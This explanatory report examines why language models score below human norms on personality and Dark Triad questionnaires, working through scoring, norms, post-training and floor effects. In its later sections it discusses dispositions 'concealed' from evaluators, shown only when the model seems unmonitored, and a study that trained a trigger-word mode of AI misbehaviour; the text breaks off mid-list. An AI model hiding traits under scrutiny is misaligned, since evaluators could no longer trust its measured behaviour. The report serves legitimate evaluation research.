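# Low scores on personality tests as traces of training in language models

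## Personality tests, human norms and the training of language models

A personality test is a questionnaire that turns a respondent's answers about themselves into scores on a few broad traits. Psychologists wrote these tests for people, but researchers now also give them to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A typical test contains the statement "I worry about things" and asks for a rating from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). If a model answers 1, and responds similarly to statements about stress and low moods, its score for neuroticism, the trait of being prone to negative emotion, will be near the bottom of the human range.

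Scores like this are common. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) cites six studies that found low neuroticism in language models. Training may explain these scores. A model learns from a vast amount of human writing, plenty of it anxious, yet the finished chatbot gives answers that indicate almost no worry, so perhaps training removed a disposition, meaning a tendency to act or answer in a certain way across many situations. The low scores might also come from the test itself, which nobody designed for language models. Deciding between these explanations requires some knowledge of how the score is produced and what training does to a model.

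### The traits

The Big Five model describes personality with five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists derived them by summarising the words people use to describe one another. Each trait splits into narrower facets. Johnson (2014), in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, presented a 120-statement test with four statements for each of 30 facets. The six facets of neuroticism are anxiety, anger, depression, self-consciousness, immoderation and vulnerability, and the first anxiety statement is "Worry about things". A low neuroticism score therefore implies an even temper and little trouble resisting temptation, as well as little worry.

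HEXACO is a rival model with six traits. It adds honesty-humility, which runs from sincere and modest at one end to greedy and manipulative at the other. It also defines some of the other traits differently. Its emotionality trait covers fear, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality, while anger falls at the low end of agreeableness. A low emotionality score is therefore related to a low neuroticism score but not equivalent to it.

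The Dark Triad is a group of three socially aversive traits: narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement), Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation of others) and psychopathy (callousness combined with impulsiveness). Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams introduced the grouping in 2002. Dark Triad questionnaires measure differences within the general population, so a high psychopathy score on one is not a diagnosis.

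### From answers to a percentile

Personality tests include items keyed in two directions. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item raises the trait score, and agreeing with a reverse-keyed item lowers it. On a five-point scale, the scorer flips a reverse-keyed answer by subtracting it from 6. An item's direction depends on what the scale measures. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain collection of test statements. In its sample questionnaire, the worry item has a minus sign, meaning it is reverse-keyed, because the questionnaire scores emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism.

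Here is one score worked through. All the numbers are invented.

| Statement | Keying for neuroticism | Answer | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| I worry about things | forward | 1 | 1 |
| I get stressed out easily | forward | 2 | 2 |
| I am relaxed most of the time | reverse | 5 | 1 |
| I seldom feel blue | reverse | 4 | 2 |

The mean is 1.5. On its own that number means little, since few people choose the top of the scale for statements about their own misery. What gives it meaning is a comparison with human norms, the scores of a reference sample of people. If the people in the sample average 2.9 with a standard deviation of 0.75, then

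$$z = \frac{1.5 - 2.9}{0.75} \approx -1.87$$

so the model sits 1.87 standard deviations below the human mean. If human scores follow a normal curve, about 3% of people score lower, which puts the model at the 3rd percentile. By the rule of thumb that IPIP suggests, anyone more than half a standard deviation below the mean counts as low, which takes in about 31% of people. This report's term for a result much further down, near the bottom of the norms, is a low-end score.

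The percentile is also sensitive to single ratings because it is based on only four items. If the model had rated the worry statement 2 instead of 1, the mean would be 1.75 and the percentile about the 6th.

The choice of comparison sample matters just as much. If the model's score of 1.5 is compared with a calmer sample whose mean is 2.5, the model moves up to the 9th percentile. IPIP's *Information about Norms and Data Sets* warns that most ready-made norms are misleading and advises comparing respondents with their own group, such as the other students in a class. A language model has no such group, and no age or sex by which to choose one. Johnson's largest sample consisted of 619,150 visitors to his website, whose average age was 25. It is suitable for comparison as long as it is not treated as representative of people in general.

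Some studies use no norms. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 11 questionnaires to 22 models and rescaled every score to run from 0 to 100. They report high neuroticism in almost all the models, the reverse of the usual result. However, a score of 70 on that scale doesn't show how many people would score higher, so it can't be read as a percentile.

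### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far a measurement repeats itself across items, wordings and occasions. For agreement among the items of a scale, psychologists mostly use Cronbach's alpha. With $k$ items, item variances $\sigma_i^2$ and a variance $\sigma_T^2$ for the total score,

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

When respondents who give a high rating to one worry statement also give high ratings to the others, their totals vary far more than they would if the statements were unrelated, and alpha approaches 1. Johnson found an alpha of .90 for neuroticism among 21,588 people. Researchers often treat .70 as the minimum for research use.

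Alpha depends on variation between respondents, and one model answering as itself is only one respondent. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) created this variation by prompting each model in 1,250 different ways. Each prompt told the model to answer in keeping with a short biography, such as that of an animal-shelter worker who likes mushroom ravioli. As a result, alpha measured how coherently a model plays many characters. A model could do that well and still be erratic when answering as itself.

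Validity is how far a score measures what its users claim it measures. Serapio-García and colleagues checked three kinds of evidence for it:

- Convergent validity: the score rises and falls with other measures of the same trait.
- Discriminant validity: it stays fairly independent of measures of different traits.
- Criterion validity: it relates to outside outcomes that theory connects with the trait.

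They found stronger evidence of reliability and validity in larger models and those with instruction tuning (described below). However, their outside criteria were 11 other psychometric tests, so this part of the evidence relates test answers to other test answers.

In a sample of 160 people, Johnson found that neuroticism scores on his 120-item test correlated at .49 with ratings by acquaintances, so people who report little worry tend to strike others as calm. This link cannot be assumed for language models. Zierahn and colleagues list six features that define personality in psychology, among them stability over time, consistency across situations and influence on behaviour, and argue that language models fully meet none of them. They also point to items such as "I leave my belongings around", which make no sense for a program. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals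 a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), earlier research has established that models answer consistently enough to be scored, but not that their scores mean what the same scores would mean for a person.

### How a base model becomes an assistant

Developers first train a base model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Given the first lines of a diary, a base model continues the diary, and those lines mostly determine whether the diarist turns out miserable or serene. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant with a recognisable manner of its own. It usually has several stages, which developers order and combine in different ways.

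In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example conversations with good answers and trains the model to make those answers more likely. When the examples are instructions paired with suitable responses, people call this instruction tuning.

Preference optimisation uses comparisons. A person, or another model, sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. In the older version of the method, the developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer a number $r$ such that the probability of a judge preferring answer A to answer B is

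$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and adjust the assistant straight from the pairs.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a reward model or from an automatic check, such as running code against tests. Developers often subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its earlier version, to help preserve what it has already learned.

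None of these stages needs to involve a personality test. A rater who compares two replies to an angry customer will tend to choose the patient one without thinking about neuroticism. Thousands of such choices favour an even, friendly tone. Developers also have commercial and safety reasons to want this tone, since an assistant that panics, sulks or threatens people is a bad product and sometimes a dangerous one. Serapio-García and colleagues mention chatbots that showed undesirable personalities in public, and refer to press coverage of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which declared its love to a New York Times reporter in February 2023.

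Researchers can also train a model on the test directly. *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on Big Five statements paired with answers that were agreeable and low in neuroticism. The model became more positive and more emotionally stable.

Training can plausibly produce low scores, but it is harder to establish that it did so in a given model. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, tested nine models and found a shared pattern of high emotional stability and low scores for dominance and sadistic impulses. They call this pattern "alignment-shaped", where alignment means making models act as people intend. They attribute the pattern to training, but they tested only finished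 assistants, with no base model or intermediate stage for comparison, so they did not observe training producing it.

### Giving the test to a model

According to IPIP's guidance, the order of the items and the number of answer options generally do not matter very much when people take the test. A researcher testing a language model has more choices to make and less reason to assume that they are harmless.

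Researchers can present test items one at a time or together. Shao and colleagues sent each of their 157 items in a separate request, with no record of the others. Fedorinina and colleagues put a whole questionnaire into one prompt, which is closer to how a person takes a test but lets a model match its later answers to its earlier ones.

The system prompt is a block of instructions that comes before the user's message and sets the terms of the conversation. Shao and colleagues used it to state the rules of the test and to explain how a model should apply to itself statements written for humans, which the questionnaire alone does not cover.

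Temperature controls how much chance affects each answer. If a model gives option $i$ an internal score $s_i$, it picks that option with probability proportional to $e^{s_i/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. Near zero, the model almost always gives its most probable answer, and at higher temperatures it gives other answers more often. Researchers therefore repeat the test. Shao and colleagues made five runs per language at the default temperature, while Fedorinina and colleagues made three runs at each of four temperatures. Close agreement between runs is almost guaranteed at zero temperature. At higher temperatures, it suggests that chance had little effect on the results, but it doesn't show whether different wording would have changed them.

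The simplest way to score a model's response is to let it write its answer and look for a digit. Serapio-García and colleagues instead compared the probabilities the model assigned to each permitted answer, "1" through "5", as the next piece of text, and took the highest. This works on base models, which may not follow instructions. It also always yields a score, which is useful but can hide the answer the model would most likely have given. For example, if a model has a 95% chance of replying that it has no feelings to report, the method ignores that reply and ranks the five digits within the remaining 5%.

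When a model writes freely, refusals appear as missing data. Shao and colleagues submitted each item up to five times, stopping at the first valid rating, but 13.32% of all items and 27.44% of emotional-stability items stayed unanswered. DeepSeek-V3.2 left the most items unrated, 37.81%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite the fewest, 1.94%. These figures understate how often the models refused, because an item that a model declines half the time would go unanswered in all five attempts only about 3% of the time. The study then averaged the valid answers, so some emotional-stability scores may rest on just the few items a model rated.

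A numerical rating can also conceal a refusal to answer. When Fedorinina and colleagues asked their models to explain their ratings, OpenAI's o4-mini replied that it had no real self on which to base a preference, so it had decided to answer "1" throughout. The researchers caution that such explanations may not reflect what happened inside the model. But a respondent who answered "1" to every item would get the lowest possible score on a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items.

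## Where language models score below human norms

Fedorinina and colleagues found high neuroticism in almost all the models they tested, especially Google's Gemma 3 and GigaChat, from the Russian company Sber. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6-Luna (also called GPT-6-Luna in the paper) had the lowest scores.

The lack of human norms is one obstacle to comparing this result with the low scores in other studies. Another is the prompt, which was written in Russian and told each model that it was a human taking a questionnaire, and that it should imagine typical situations and give the first answer that came to mind. The researchers chose this wording because it led to the fewest refusals and the most usable answers, but a model that follows it may be describing an imagined person. A third obstacle is that the neuroticism scores came from the Eysenck Personality Inventory and varied more from run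 to run than scores on the study's two other general personality questionnaires.

Fifteen Russian-speaking volunteers aged 22 to 33 also filled in the study's questionnaires, then gave the same ones to the chatbot they normally used. Compared with their users, the chatbots had lower anxiety and depression scores and more secure attachment, but higher scores on several scales of aggression, hostility and socially desirable answering. The sample is far too small to provide norms, and anxiety symptoms are not the same as neuroticism. Still, the chatbots look calmer than their users in this comparison, even though their scores look troubled when read only against a scale of 0 to 100.

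### What counts as low

A score is low against human norms if it falls well below the mean of a human sample. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023), in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, set the cutoff at one standard deviation below the mean. About 16% of people would score below that if scores followed a normal curve. This is stricter than IPIP's cutoff of half a standard deviation, but a score at this level is still some way from the low end of the scale.

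A score can also be low only relative to other models. If nine models average 3.5 for neuroticism and a tenth scores 3.0, the tenth is low for the group but still about average for a person. A score can also be low relative to that of an imaginary human. EarthPilot's *If LLMs are all persona, whose persona are they?* had each of 31 models answer once as itself and once as a typical human.

Finally, a score can be at the floor, the lowest value the questionnaire allows. On a five-point scale, the floor is an average of 1 after reverse-keyed answers are flipped.

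A trait with a low raw score is often not far below the human mean. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment (2026)* reports scores on the Short Dark Triad (SD3), a 27-statement questionnaire, for a group of models before the researchers trained them to behave badly. The models scored 2.16 on psychopathy, 2.65 on narcissism and 2.73 on Machiavellianism. People also score low on psychopathy, so by the human norms in the table below, the models are only 0.03 standard deviations under the human mean on that trait. They are 0.74 standard deviations under it on Machiavellianism, their highest raw score.

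### Neuroticism

Bodroža and colleagues published one of the few tables comparing several models with human means and standard deviations. The models are old by now. The researchers tested GPT-3 in December 2022 and, at a reviewer's request, six others in June 2024. Each model took each questionnaire twice, five days apart. The human figures for negative emotionality (the second Big Five Inventory's, or BFI-2's, name for neuroticism) come from an internet sample, and those for the dark traits are averages from three studies by the SD3's developers.

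The number in brackets after each model's mean is its distance from the human mean in human standard deviations, calculated from the published figures. A dagger marks scores where the two sets of answers agreed too little to meet the study's standard for interpretation.

| | Negative emotionality | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, mean (SD) | 3.07 (0.87) | 3.15 (0.57) | 2.82 (0.53) | 2.18 (0.59) |
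| GPT-3 | 2.58 (−0.56)† | 2.67 (−0.84)† | 2.50 (−0.60) | 2.50 (+0.54)† |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.96 (−0.13) | 3.34 (+0.33)† | 3.06 (+0.45)† | 2.84 (+1.12)† |
| GPT-4 | 2.33 (−0.85)† | 2.17 (−1.72) | 2.61 (−0.40)† | 1.84 (−0.58) |
| GPT-4o | 3.04 (−0.03) | 2.28 (−1.53) | 2.72 (−0.19) | 1.89 (−0.49) |
| Gemini | 2.71 (−0.41)† | 2.44 (−1.25) | 3.17 (+0.66)† | 2.17 (−0.02) |
| Llama 3 | 2.50 (−0.66) | 2.45 (−1.23) | 3.00 (+0.34) | 2.00 (−0.31) |
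| Mixtral | 2.67 (−0.46) | 3.89 (+1.30) | 2.56 (−0.49)† | 2.17 (−0.02)† |
| Lowest possible | 1.00 (−2.38) | 1.00 (−3.77) | 1.00 (−3.43) | 1.00 (−2.00) |

All seven models score below the human mean for negative emotionality, but none is a full standard deviation below it, and GPT-4o is almost at the mean. GPT-4 has the largest gap, which is marked with a dagger because its two sets of answers agreed less than chance would predict. Its overall score was exactly 2.33 on both occasions, even though it rated the individual statements differently.

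An earlier paper, *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022), found much the same for GPT-4. It used the original Big Five Inventory and compared neuroticism scores with a US average of 2.90 (standard deviation 0.82). GPT-4 scored 2.32, or 0.71 standard deviations below the average, while GPT-3, InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-chat-7B were all within a tenth of a standard deviation of the average. On either study's figures, between a fifth and a quarter of people would score lower than GPT-4, so it is fair to call GPT-4 calmer than average, but not abnormally calm.

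Emotionality, a HEXACO trait that includes fear and anxiety, is not low in these models. The human mean in Bodroža and colleagues' table is 3.12, with a standard deviation of 0.63. The four models whose answers were stable enough to interpret ranged from 0.13 standard deviations below that mean (GPT-3) to 0.51 above it (Llama 3). If training removed negative emotion in general, this trait should have fallen as well.

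Models released since then may score lower. Shao and colleagues found high emotional stability in the nine models they tested. In Fedorinina and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 90.74 out of 100 for emotional stability on Cattell's 16PF, another general personality questionnaire. Neither result gives a gap in human standard deviations that can be compared with those in the table.

### Machiavellianism and psychopathy

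The clearest low scores in the table are for Machiavellianism. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 3 all scored between 1.2 and 1.7 standard deviations below the human mean, and their answers were stable enough to interpret. If human scores follow a normal curve, about 4% of people would score lower than GPT-4. Mixtral is an exception, at 1.30 standard deviations above the mean. It also scored above average on agreeableness and altruism, which is strange because manipulative people are usually low in agreeableness.

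Li and colleagues had found the opposite in early models. They gave the SD3 to five of them and averaged ten earlier studies, with 7,863 participants in total, for their human figures:

| | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, mean (SD) | 2.96 (0.65) | 2.97 (0.61) | 2.09 (0.63) |
| GPT-3 | 3.13 | 3.02 | 2.93 |
| InstructGPT | 3.54 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.26 | 3.34 | 2.13 |
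| GPT-4 | 3.19 | 3.37 | 1.85 |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 3.31 | 3.36 | 2.69 |

Fourteen of the fifteen model scores are above the human mean. The exception is GPT-4's psychopathy score, which is 0.38 standard deviations below it. Psychopathy also falls steadily along the GPT series, from 1.33 standard deviations above the mean in GPT-3, while Machiavellianism and narcissism don't. (The paper describes its human standard deviations as those of the ten study means. They are about the size of the differences between individual people, so these gaps are best taken as approximate.)

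*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) still cites the early result as a sign of "latent dark traits" in GPT models. The result is out of date as a description of current models, but the difference between the two studies can't be explained simply by older models being darker, because both tested GPT-4. Li and colleagues give it 3.19 for Machiavellianism, slightly above average, while Bodroža and colleagues give it 2.17, far below average.

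Different norms explain little of this. Switching to the norms that Bodroža and colleagues used moves GPT-4's score of 3.19 from 0.35 standard deviations above the mean to 0.07 above, still far from −1.72. Most of the difference must come from the answers. Li and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, told it that it was taking a test, and asked whether it agreed with each statement and why. Bodroža and colleagues tested GPT-4 a year later and told it to pretend to be a human. Either the model or the prompt could be responsible, and comparing the two studies can't show which.

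The gaps are much smaller for psychopathy. The four interpretable scores in the first table are 0.02 to 0.58 standard deviations below the human mean. One reason is that people already score low on this trait. The human mean is 2.18, so a model that rejected every psychopathic statement as strongly as possible would be only two standard deviations below it, compared with almost four if it did the same on Machiavellianism. A larger gap on one trait therefore doesn't show that training affected that trait more strongly.

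### Narcissism

Models match or exceed people more often on narcissism than on the other dark traits. All five models that Li and colleagues tested scored above the human mean, by 0.08 to 0.85 standard deviations. In Bodroža and colleagues' table, GPT-3.5, Gemini and Llama 3 are also above the human mean, but only Llama 3 answered consistently enough for its score to count.

Llama 3 scored exactly 3.00 for narcissism on both occasions, which is the middle of the scale. The human mean is 2.82, because people on the whole reject statements about their own grandeur. A respondent who chose "neither agree nor disagree" for every item would therefore score slightly above the human mean, so scores in that range may reflect only neutral answering. The same respondent would score 1.39 standard deviations above the human mean for psychopathy and almost exactly at the mean for negative emotionality.

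Higher scores need a different explanation, which may partly lie in how the models describe their abilities. Bodroža and colleagues also measured agentic management, the tendency to exaggerate one's competence, status and cleverness. GPT-4o scored 1.21 standard deviations above the human mean and Llama 3 scored 1.38 above. When a person agrees with several flattering statements about their intellect, it suggests boasting. But a chatbot that can discuss almost any subject in dozens of languages may be describing itself accurately when it agrees with some of them, and the questionnaire can't distinguish accurate description from exaggeration.

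### Clinical scales

Clinical questionnaires measure symptoms, such as low mood over the past two weeks, or the traits found in personality disorders. Fedorinina and colleagues used five symptom questionnaires, including the Beck inventories for anxiety and depression. GPT-5.6-Luna's answers indicated no symptoms on the depression and anxiety scales. GigaChat had the highest depression scores, and most models' answers indicated more anxiety than depression.

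The symptom findings are less solid than the personality scores because the symptom scales were the least stable part of the study. Different anxiety questionnaires gave similar rankings of the models, with correlations between .44 and .76, but the correlations between depression questionnaires were weaker and only one was statistically significant. Whether a model counts as depressed therefore depends a good deal on the questionnaire used.

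The scores also depend on the role a model plays. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) cast models as therapy clients and then gave them clinical questionnaires. The models scored extremely high, according to The Decoder's article *AI models score off the charts on psychiatric tests*.

The Personality Inventory for DSM-5 (PID-5) is the standard questionnaire for personality disorders. In *Mind the (AI) Gap*, Hamalwa adapted it for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, treated each model as a "patient" and compared the results with published human norms. Norms can show that a score is unusual, but not that it amounts to a disorder. To diagnose a person, a clinician also looks for lasting damage to their relationships, work or sense of self, and it's unclear what would count as such damage in a chatbot. A report that a model has "clinically significant" PID-5 scores therefore describes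 only the model's answers.

### The floor of the scale

Suppose one model writes anxiously in one conversation out of fifty and another never does. Both may answer 1 to every statement about worry because the scale offers nothing lower. They would then get the same score despite behaving differently, which is known as a floor effect.

Fedorinina and colleagues' figures contain a neat example. They measured the stability of each scale by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation over repeated runs divided by the mean:

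$$CV = \frac{s}{\bar{x}} \times 100$$

When the mean is close to zero, a small change in the scores produces a large coefficient of variation. For $n$ scores that can't be negative, the coefficient has a maximum of $100\sqrt{n}\%$, which it reaches only if all the scores but one are zero. GPT-5.4-mini had nine runs, so its maximum is 300%, which is also the largest value the study reports for it. GPT-5.5 had six runs, and its largest value is 244.95%, which is $100\sqrt{6}\%$. These models therefore seem to have scored zero in every run except one on the scales where they looked least stable. Fedorinina and colleagues advise caution with such extreme values.

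A floor also weakens correlations. To find out whether neuroticism scores predict anything, a researcher needs models that differ in neuroticism, and a floor squeezes them together. The usual correction for a restricted range shows how much is lost. If a correlation is $r$ among people, and the models' scores are only $u$ times as spread out as people's, the expected correlation among the models is

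$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(u^2 - 1)}}$$

The mean negative emotionality scores of the seven models in Bodroža and colleagues' table have a standard deviation of about 0.25, compared with 0.87 for people, so the ratio $u$ is about 0.29. With that spread, a relationship as strong as the one Johnson found between people's neuroticism scores and their acquaintances' ratings (.49) would appear as a correlation of about .16, and a researcher would need roughly 300 models to detect it reliably. A weak correlation in a study of 20 or 30 models is therefore poor evidence either way about whether the scores mean anything.

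The seven models in that table score close together but above the lowest possible score. Some newer models also score above the minimum, at least on dark traits. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, under neutral instructions and again with prompts that presented the test as part of a job application or a court case. Most of the models scored lower on dark traits when the prompt gave them a reason to look good, so their neutral scores must have been above the minimum.

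### Comparing a model with a sample of people

Human norms come from thousands of people who each took the test once, whereas a model's score is usually an average over many runs of the same model. Li and colleagues sampled three answers for each of the 120 possible orders of the five answer options, for a total of 360 answers per statement. Averaging removes a lot of chance variation, but it can also produce a score that the model never gave.

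GPT-4's mean score for public self-consciousness, a measure of concern about how one appears to others, hides a large difference between two test occasions. Bodroža and colleagues report a mean of 6.50 and a standard deviation of 9.19, which are possible only if the two scores were 0 and 13. The human mean is 13.85, with a standard deviation of 4.45. GPT-4 therefore got the lowest possible score on one occasion and came close to the human average on the other, while its mean suggests a respondent moderately below average. The study's reliability check rightly excluded this score from the comparison, but readers of a study that reports only averages couldn't detect the inconsistency.

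The standard deviation next to a model's mean measures how much that one model's scores vary, while the one next to the human mean measures how much people differ from each other. A small standard deviation for a model therefore doesn't mean that models in general are alike.

Bodroža and colleagues also object that the human scores Li and colleagues used often came from students and other groups unlike the general public. For the Big Five and HEXACO, they used online community samples, which they considered a better match for language models.

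Some test items describe things that only someone with a body can do or feel. HEXACO includes "I clean my office or home quite frequently", and others about visiting art galleries or travelling in bad weather. Bodroža and colleagues suggest that models have to improvise on such items, and that this may be why their HEXACO answers were less stable than their BFI-2 answers. The problem is greater with symptom questionnaires. One scale in Fedorinina and colleagues' study measures bodily complaints, and average scores on it were sometimes close to zero. A program without a body has no headaches to report, so a zero there is accurate, and no training is needed to explain it. The same may be true of poor sleep and lost appetite, which count towards a depression score.

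Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying AI Psychology*, extend this argument to emotion as a whole. They accept emotional variability as a valid dimension for people but consider it meaningless for language models, which lack the biological mechanisms that produce human emotions. If they are right, a model's low neuroticism score is uninformative. However, their own benchmark includes the neuroticism scale of the Big Five Inventory, and there is a reasonable case for keeping it. A model can write in an agitated or calm style whether or not it feels anything, and a questionnaire might pick up that difference. Showing that it does would require comparing the scores with what models write elsewhere.

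Popa and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the human questionnaire with TRAIT, a set of 8,000 items that place the original statements in realistic situations. They argue that human questionnaires assume introspection, stable internal states and consistent answering, and that none of these holds for language models. TRAIT is more suitable for a model, but the study compares each model with its own answers under neutral instructions, so it can show that a model's psychopathy score fell, but not whether the score started below a person's.

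## What it means for a disposition to be trained away

Even a score far below the human mean doesn't show what happened to the disposition during training. Suppose a base model readily continues anxious diaries, and the assistant made from it rates "I worry about things" as 1. At least four things could have happened during training, and each would lead us to expect different behavior from the assistant in untested conversations.

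### Four states behind one low score

Training may *weaken* the disposition, so that the assistant writes anxiously less often than before in every kind of setting. This has to be a claim about averages, because models' answers already vary with the situation. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) gave eight models five situations for each description of a trait. For just over half of the descriptions of agreeableness and extraversion, the models chose the high-trait answer in two or three of the five situations.

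The disposition may instead be *unclaimed*, meaning that training has changed only how the assistant describes itself. The assistant still frets in its writing, apologises too much and predicts disaster, but it doesn't rate itself as a worrier. Training would have this effect if it taught the model a self-attribution gate, which is a refusal to claim a state for itself while still ascribing it to a simulated person.

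A *conditional* disposition is absent by default but returns in certain contexts, such as a role, a topic or a phrase in the system prompt. For example, the assistant might be calm with every customer but anxious when the text resembles a diary.

Finally, the disposition may be *concealed*, meaning the model has it but gives low answers because of who might read them. Judged by behavior alone, this is a special kind of conditional disposition, where the condition is whether anyone is watching. Unlike other conditional dispositions, which can depend on one particular word, concealment has to follow the meaning of the situation. The score should rise with any wording that implies privacy and fall with any wording that implies scrutiny.

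| State | Answering as itself | Playing an ordinary person | After a change of context | Behaviour in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened | Low | Near the human mean | Still low | Less of the trait than before training |
| Unclaimed | Low | Near the human mean | Still low while the model speaks for itself | As much of the trait as before |
| Conditional | Low | Near the human mean | High when the cue is present | Little of the trait without the cue, more with it |
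| Concealed | Low | Near the human mean | High when the prompt implies that the answers have no consequences | Little of the trait under apparent monitoring, more without it |

When a model answers a questionnaire as itself, its answers fill in only the first of these columns, where all four states look alike. Weakened and unclaimed dispositions differ only in the last column, so telling them apart takes evidence about behaviour. The claim that a disposition is weakened is easier to refute than to confirm, because a conditional disposition looks the same as a weakened one until someone tries the right cue. A model can also be in different states for different traits.

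### Portraying a trait

The column for playing an ordinary person assumes that the model can still portray the trait, which is different from having the disposition. A model with no tendency to panic might still write a convincing panic attack, just as a gentle novelist can write a convincing murderer. If training damages the ability to portray a trait, the model will score low on it in any role, whatever its own dispositions.

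There is some evidence of such damage. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading chatbots act 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another model then looked for places where the performance departed from the character and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the sum of these ratings, $D_m$ is the largest of them and $T$ is the number of turns the character speaks. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Models had most trouble with manipulative and deceitful characters, and often replaced scheming with plain aggression.

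The decline is consistent but not large. By the formula, the gap of 0.59 between paragons and villains amounts to roughly one extra minor slip per character, if the dialogues are equally long. Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, which is plausible, but their main comparison is between finished assistants. Other causes are also possible. For example, models may have seen fewer villains, who made up only 2.6% of the portrayals in the collection from which the researchers drew their test.

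### What prompts can elicit on TRAIT

Popa and colleagues used TRAIT, a test that Lee and colleagues built from the 71 statements in two human questionnaires, the Big Five Inventory and the SD3. GPT-4 expanded these statements into 1,600 descriptions of a trait and then into situations with four possible answers each. Two of the answers are typical of someone high in the trait and two of someone low in it. In one situation, a person who walks to clear their mind has begun inviting friends, and the walks are no longer peaceful. The model is asked what the person should do, and recommending more company counts towards extraversion. The score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how strongly the model favours the high-trait answers. Two psychology professionals judged which level of the trait 200 of the answers expressed, and they agreed with the intended level 97.5% of the time.

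TRAIT asks the model to pick the best of four recommendations, not to describe itself, so the model refuses only about 3% of the time when it answers freely, compared with roughly half the time on the human questionnaires. A self-attribution gate is therefore a poor explanation for a low TRAIT score. GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet scored between 0 and 11 on the three dark traits, which suggests that these traits are low in more than the models' self-descriptions, although picking a recommendation is still very different from acting on one.

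Post-training may not account for all of the assistants' low scores on the dark traits. The five assistants in the study averaged 9.3 on these traits, while the four base models averaged 27.0, already well below the 50 that random choice would give. The two groups are mostly different models, not the same models before and after post-training, so the gap of about 18 points is only a rough guide to its effect.

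Lee and colleagues then tried to bring the traits back. They told four assistants to display a high or low level of each trait, using three kinds of prompt from earlier work, and scored how well the answers matched the instruction. When the instruction was to score high, the average was 85.6, but psychopathy reached 79.8 and neuroticism 72.3. Machiavellianism and narcissism reached 87.3 and 85.4. The researchers also list low conscientiousness as hard to elicit. They suspect that psychopathy is the dark trait closest to the harms that developers train against, so training may make it harder to elicit with prompts.

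The paper's introduction goes further and claims that prompting "can not elicit" a high level of psychopathy. That is too strong, because a score of 79.8 means that the models mostly favoured the psychopathic answers when told to. Weak instruction-following may account for part of the shortfall, since the four models' scores for following such prompts, whatever the trait, ranged from 95.2 for GPT-4 to 73.3 for Llama2-7B-chat. A model in any of the four states could portray psychopathy when instructed to, so the result mainly concerns the ability to portray it.

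Those models dated from 2024. Popa and colleagues tested newer ones and also explicitly instructed them to make a bad impression. When the models were prompted to present a ruthless profile in a job assessment, most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points. Psychopathy scores rose sharply in several models but less evenly. This unevenness could be a remnant of the resistance that Lee and colleagues found, or it could come from the prompt, because the role of a calculating strategist suits Machiavellianism better than impulsive psychopathy.

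Refusals complicate these results. GPT-4.1 left between 37.4% and 61.1% of the items without a usable answer, particularly when the prompt described a court case and asked it to appear mentally impaired. Yet in the answers it did give, its scores rose about as sharply as any model's, so it could evidently portray the traits but often declined to. Choosing a manipulative answer also seems easier for models than writing as a manipulative character. Prompts readily elicit Machiavellian choices on TRAIT, but manipulative characters were among the hardest to portray for the chatbots that Yi and colleagues tested.

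### A disposition tied to one word

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, made a model whose dark traits depend on its system prompt. They wanted a way to train on data that mixes useful and harmful habits without the harmful ones spreading. Their method has three steps:

1. They gave a base model with 120 billion parameters a new word, one that had no meaning yet. They trained it on a large set of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly in a mode named by that word and normally outside it.
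2. They turned the model into an assistant with 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mention the word.
3. They fine-tuned it on harmful medical, financial and sporting advice, with the word in every system prompt.

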